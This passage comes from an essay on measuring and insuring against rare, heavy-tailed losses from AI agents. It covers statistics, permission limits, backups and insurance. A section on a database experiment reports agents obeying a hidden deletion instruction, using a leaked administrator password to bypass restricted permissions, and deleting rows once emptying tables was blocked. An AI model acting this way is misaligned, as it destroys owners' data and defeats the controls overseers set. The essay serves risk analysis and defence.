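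105, 116, 130, 148, 172, 207, 260, 353, 561, 1,523.

The recorded losses average $357,000, about a third of the true mean. The worst tenth of losses in the true distribution average $8.9 million, but the record contains only one loss from that tenth, at $1.5 million. If the next loss were $10 million, the recorded average would rise to $1.2 million, which is above the true mean.

The average is statistically unbiased. If thousands of companies each averaged ten of their own losses, the mean of those averages would be close to $1.1 million. But most companies' averages would be too low, and a few would be far too high. At a tail index of 1.15, more than 90% of individual losses are smaller than the true average, according to *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013).

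Longer records do surprisingly little to improve estimates of how much the worst events contribute to total losses. In simulations with a tail index (α) of 1.1, Taleb and Douady found that the worst 1% of losses made up 41% of the total on average in samples of 1,000 and 61% in samples of 100 million, compared with a true share of 66%. They recommend estimating the tail index and calculating the share from it.

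Uncertainty about the index α also raises the expected share of the total that comes from the worst 1%. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, that share averages 30%, compared with 22% if α is known to be 1.5.

War deaths show how large this error can be in real data. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fitted a tail with an upper limit, since a war can't kill more people than exist. The estimated true mean was up to almost three times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the threshold for including a war. That estimate depends on the fitted tail, but the recorded average is too low, as the theory predicts.

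### Where counting stops being useful

Suppose agents complete 100 million independent tasks and none causes a $10 billion loss. The upper bound on the rate of such losses is 3 in 100 million. Multiplying this bound by $10 billion shows that the expected loss could still be up to $300 per task.

Hardly anyone would believe that the true figure is so high, because it would mean three $10 billion losses in every 100 million tasks. But their doubt would come from what they know about the systems that agents can reach, not from the count of clean tasks, which doesn't rule the figure out.

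If users would accept an expected loss of at most one cent per task from such events, the rate would have to be below one in a trillion. Showing this would take 3 trillion tasks without such an event, or about 820 years at 10 million tasks a day.

For a $10,000 loss, an expected loss of one cent per task corresponds to a rate of one in a million. Three million clean tasks are enough to establish that bound, and agents complete that many in about seven hours. After 100 million clean tasks, the bound falls to 0.03 cents. Losses of this size are probably common enough that a long record would contain some, which would make the expected loss easier to estimate. If 100 million tasks included a hundred such losses, the estimate would be one cent per task, accurate to within about 20%.

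| Size of the loss | Expected loss still allowed after 100 million clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for one cent | Time at 10 million tasks a day | Time at 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.0003 | 3 million | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| $1 million | $0.03 | 300 million | 30 days | 3 days |
| $100 million | $3 | 30 billion | 8 years | 10 months |
| $1 billion | $30 | 300 billion | 82 years | 8 years |
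| $10 billion | $300 | 3 trillion | 820 years | 82 years |

To bring the expected loss from events of size L down to c per task, agents need 3L/c clean tasks. The largest loss that n clean tasks can cover is therefore

L = c × n / 3.

With c at one cent and 10 million tasks a day for a year, L is about $12 million. If the provider replaces the model every 60 days and tasks by the old model don't count, L is $2 million. Running ten times as many tasks or accepting ten cents instead of one raises both figures tenfold. At these rates, counting stops being useful for losses above a limit somewhere between a few million dollars and a few hundred million. Clustered failures would lower that limit.

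A company could try to get past this limit by extrapolating from small losses to large ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues did this for cyber incidents in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), combining 24 catastrophes of at least $1 billion with smaller events from insurance claims. Events ten times larger were 5 to 7 times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85. They expect an event that costs $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years, so events of that size alone would cost an average of $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year. The dollar figures are rough because they used the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss.

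For agents, the answer would depend almost entirely on α, which nobody has measured for them. Suppose one task in a million causes a loss above $10,000. Even if each loss above $10 billion is counted as only $10 billion, these losses add about a thousandth of a cent to the expected loss per task if α is 1.5, one cent if α is 1, and 63 cents if α is 0.7.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore recommends tail measures only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, a company should describe a severe but plausible scenario, list its assumptions, and ask whether it could survive the loss. This doesn't require estimating a probability, and it gives the company a reason to make the worst scenario less severe.

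### Limiting the largest possible loss

If no task can cost more than M, the expected loss is at most M times the rate of destructive actions. Lowering M from $10 billion to $10 million therefore tightens the bound as much as running a thousand times as many clean tasks.

Limiting the largest possible loss also lowers the true expected loss, especially when the tail is heavy, which is also when past losses are least useful for estimating it. With a minimum loss of $10,000 and an α of 0.7, the average destructive action costs about $2.1 million if losses are capped at $10 billion, and about $240,000 if they are capped at $10 million. With an α of 1.5, which gives a lighter tail, the same change lowers the average by only about 2%.

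Narrow permissions are one way to set such a limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything that one mistake can reach before the agent needs new authorisation. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce it. The guide recommends that an agent request write access for one action, on one target, for a limited time, for example to apply a single reviewed change to a database.

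Permissions can also be too narrow. One company that used agents internally for a year reported that agents with too little access made decisions based on incomplete information. The guide recommends leaving routine reading open and putting separate checks on deletions and changes to credentials. This approach doesn't protect secrets, because an agent can disclose anything it can read.

A company can also delay deletions, as Railway now does, so that people have time to cancel them, and it can keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. Both measures turn a permanent loss into an interruption, although restoring old data can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that replacing a file with a saved copy may erase a colleague's later work, and that people who have read a deleted message still know what it said.

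### An experiment on nine database systems

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published an experiment on what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake in a database. They ran 9,468 trials with six small open models on nine database systems. Tasks included cleaning up a test database beside a live one, freeing disk space, and summarising support notes, one of which contained a hidden instruction to delete orders. The researchers marked every fiftieth live record as protected. They counted a trial as a permanent loss if the agent destroyed or altered a protected record without justification and the database's own tools couldn't restore it.

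With default settings, permanent losses ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The rate varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

The agents working on Cassandra were no more careful. They destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots restored everything. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, so a real owner would have to notice the mistake within that time. Recovery reduced the share of ClickHouse trials with losses from 16% to 4%, but the researchers ran it within seconds of the mistake. The agent's report might not help the owner notice. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, mostly because it had run out of turns.

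The researchers built hazards into most tasks, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy, often because the task required removing everything that wasn't on a list. If we count only losses of original records, the highest rate was 11%, on Valkey. Part of that came from the test's layout, which put live data in the database where every connection starts.

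To test backups, the researchers used a script, rather than a model, to make a fixed list of mistakes on four systems. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and system caused a permanent loss. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, none did. This confirms that the backup procedures work, but under easy conditions, because the backup was fresh and nobody had done any legitimate work since it was made. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one mistake had created was still there after the restoration.

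Restricted permissions eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where it had occurred in 48 and 14 trials, respectively. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21, and on MySQL it fell only from 31 to 29. The results depended on which commands the restricted account could still use. On Valkey, agents had mostly lost data by emptying a whole database, which the new permissions blocked. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the account could still delete rows, as many applications need to. After the permissions blocked them from emptying a table, some agents deleted its rows instead.

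The restrictions also failed when an agent found stronger credentials. The researchers had left an administrator's password in a table. Agents saw it in 106 of the 4,032 main trials with restricted permissions and used it in 24 of those, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account couldn't make. The PocketOS agent had used the token it found in a similar way.

The number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. Repeated runs of a task nearly always ended the same way, and each system had only about a dozen distinct tasks. For MySQL, the 95% interval is 12% to 19% if the calculation treats the trials as independent, but 7% to 25% if it allows for the repetition. Kaya and colleagues added several of the analyses after seeing the first results, including the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse. They did not test leading models or commercial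 agents, and they studied only commands sent to a database, whereas the agents in the three well-known deletions destroyed the infrastructure around the database.

### Many limited losses at once

Suppose every company limits the loss its agent can cause to $10,000. If a faulty model update causes the maximum loss at a million companies, the total is $10 billion, even though every limit worked.

Agents can also cause a shared loss without sharing a defect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that rely on the same software service. Each incident has a chance s of disrupting that service for everyone. If the agents cause N incidents on average and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one common loss is

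1 − e^(−sN).

If there are 1,000 incidents a year and s is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63% a year. A firm that restricts its own agent lowers N slightly but remains exposed to everyone else's agents.

A limit on total damage works better than a limit on each action, at least inside one company. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent that delegates work passes on a damage budget as well as permissions. The company scores each resource by how much harm its loss would do, and the system deducts from the budget before every action. An agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it. If the scores are right, this stops an agent from doing unlimited damage through many small steps. But separate companies have separate budgets, and a bad update could exhaust all of them on the same day.

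### Why pooling fails

Insurers usually deal with rare losses by pooling them. If losses are independent and have a finite variance, quadrupling the number of policies halves the uncertainty in the average loss per policy. With α between 1 and 2, pooling still reduces the uncertainty, but more slowly. Halving it takes 8 times as many policies at an α of 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at 1.1.

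Below an α of 1, pooling makes matters worse. Suppose 100 companies agree to share all their losses equally. For one company's share to exceed $10 million, the total must exceed $1 billion, and by the single-big-jump principle this probably takes one loss of that size. There are 100 companies that could suffer it, but a loss 100 times as large is 100^α times as rare. Sharing therefore multiplies each company's chance of paying more than $10 million by about

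100^(1 − α).

With α at 1.5, the chance falls to a tenth. With α at 0.7, it becomes four times as high.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that the average of several independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely to exceed any given amount than a single such loss is. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, extends the result to further distributions and to losses that aren't all alike. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that firms facing such losses would have no reason to share them.

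Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite, and Vincent also shows that sharing independent losses with a finite mean makes them less variable. But the maximum can be far too high for sharing to help an actual insurer. An insurer that sells 10,000 annual policies at $10,000 each collects $100 million a year, so a single $10 billion loss would consume 100 years of premiums. Trout and colleagues warn that when one loss can far exceed the rest of an insurer's business, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

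A policy limit fixes this for separate losses. If the insurer pays at most $10 million per policy, the worst single loss costs a tenth of its annual premiums. But if a defect in a shared model causes the maximum loss at 1% of its customers, the insurer owes $1 billion, or ten years of premiums.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with what 26 insurance products and exclusions publicly cover in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They single out the failure of a widely used model as the one new kind of problem for insurers. Such a failure violates three usual conditions for insurance: losses are independent, the largest loss has a limit, and customers can afford the premium. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a provider's mistake that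 hits many customers together.

Insurers respond by excluding such losses. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms insurers filed to exclude AI risks from existing policies. They recommend a narrower exclusion, for failures of the underlying model, in policies written specifically for AI. To apply it, an insurer must establish whether the model or the customer's configuration caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

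Insurers also have to define what counts as one loss. Suppose a software company's agent deletes the data of 100 customers, costing each $1 million, and the company's policy pays up to $10 million per loss. The insurer pays $10 million if the deletions count as one loss, but $100 million if they count as 100 losses and the policy doesn't also limit the total. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

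Policies written specifically for AI currently pay at most about $50 million, so a company that lost $10 billion would bear at least 99.5% of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. Henderson and colleagues describe a once-in-206-years cyber event that would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, yet they consider it manageable compared with other kinds of insurance. The two views are compatible if most of the loss is uninsured. Insurance currently covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses, so insurers would pay $1 billion to $25 billion of the cost of such an event.
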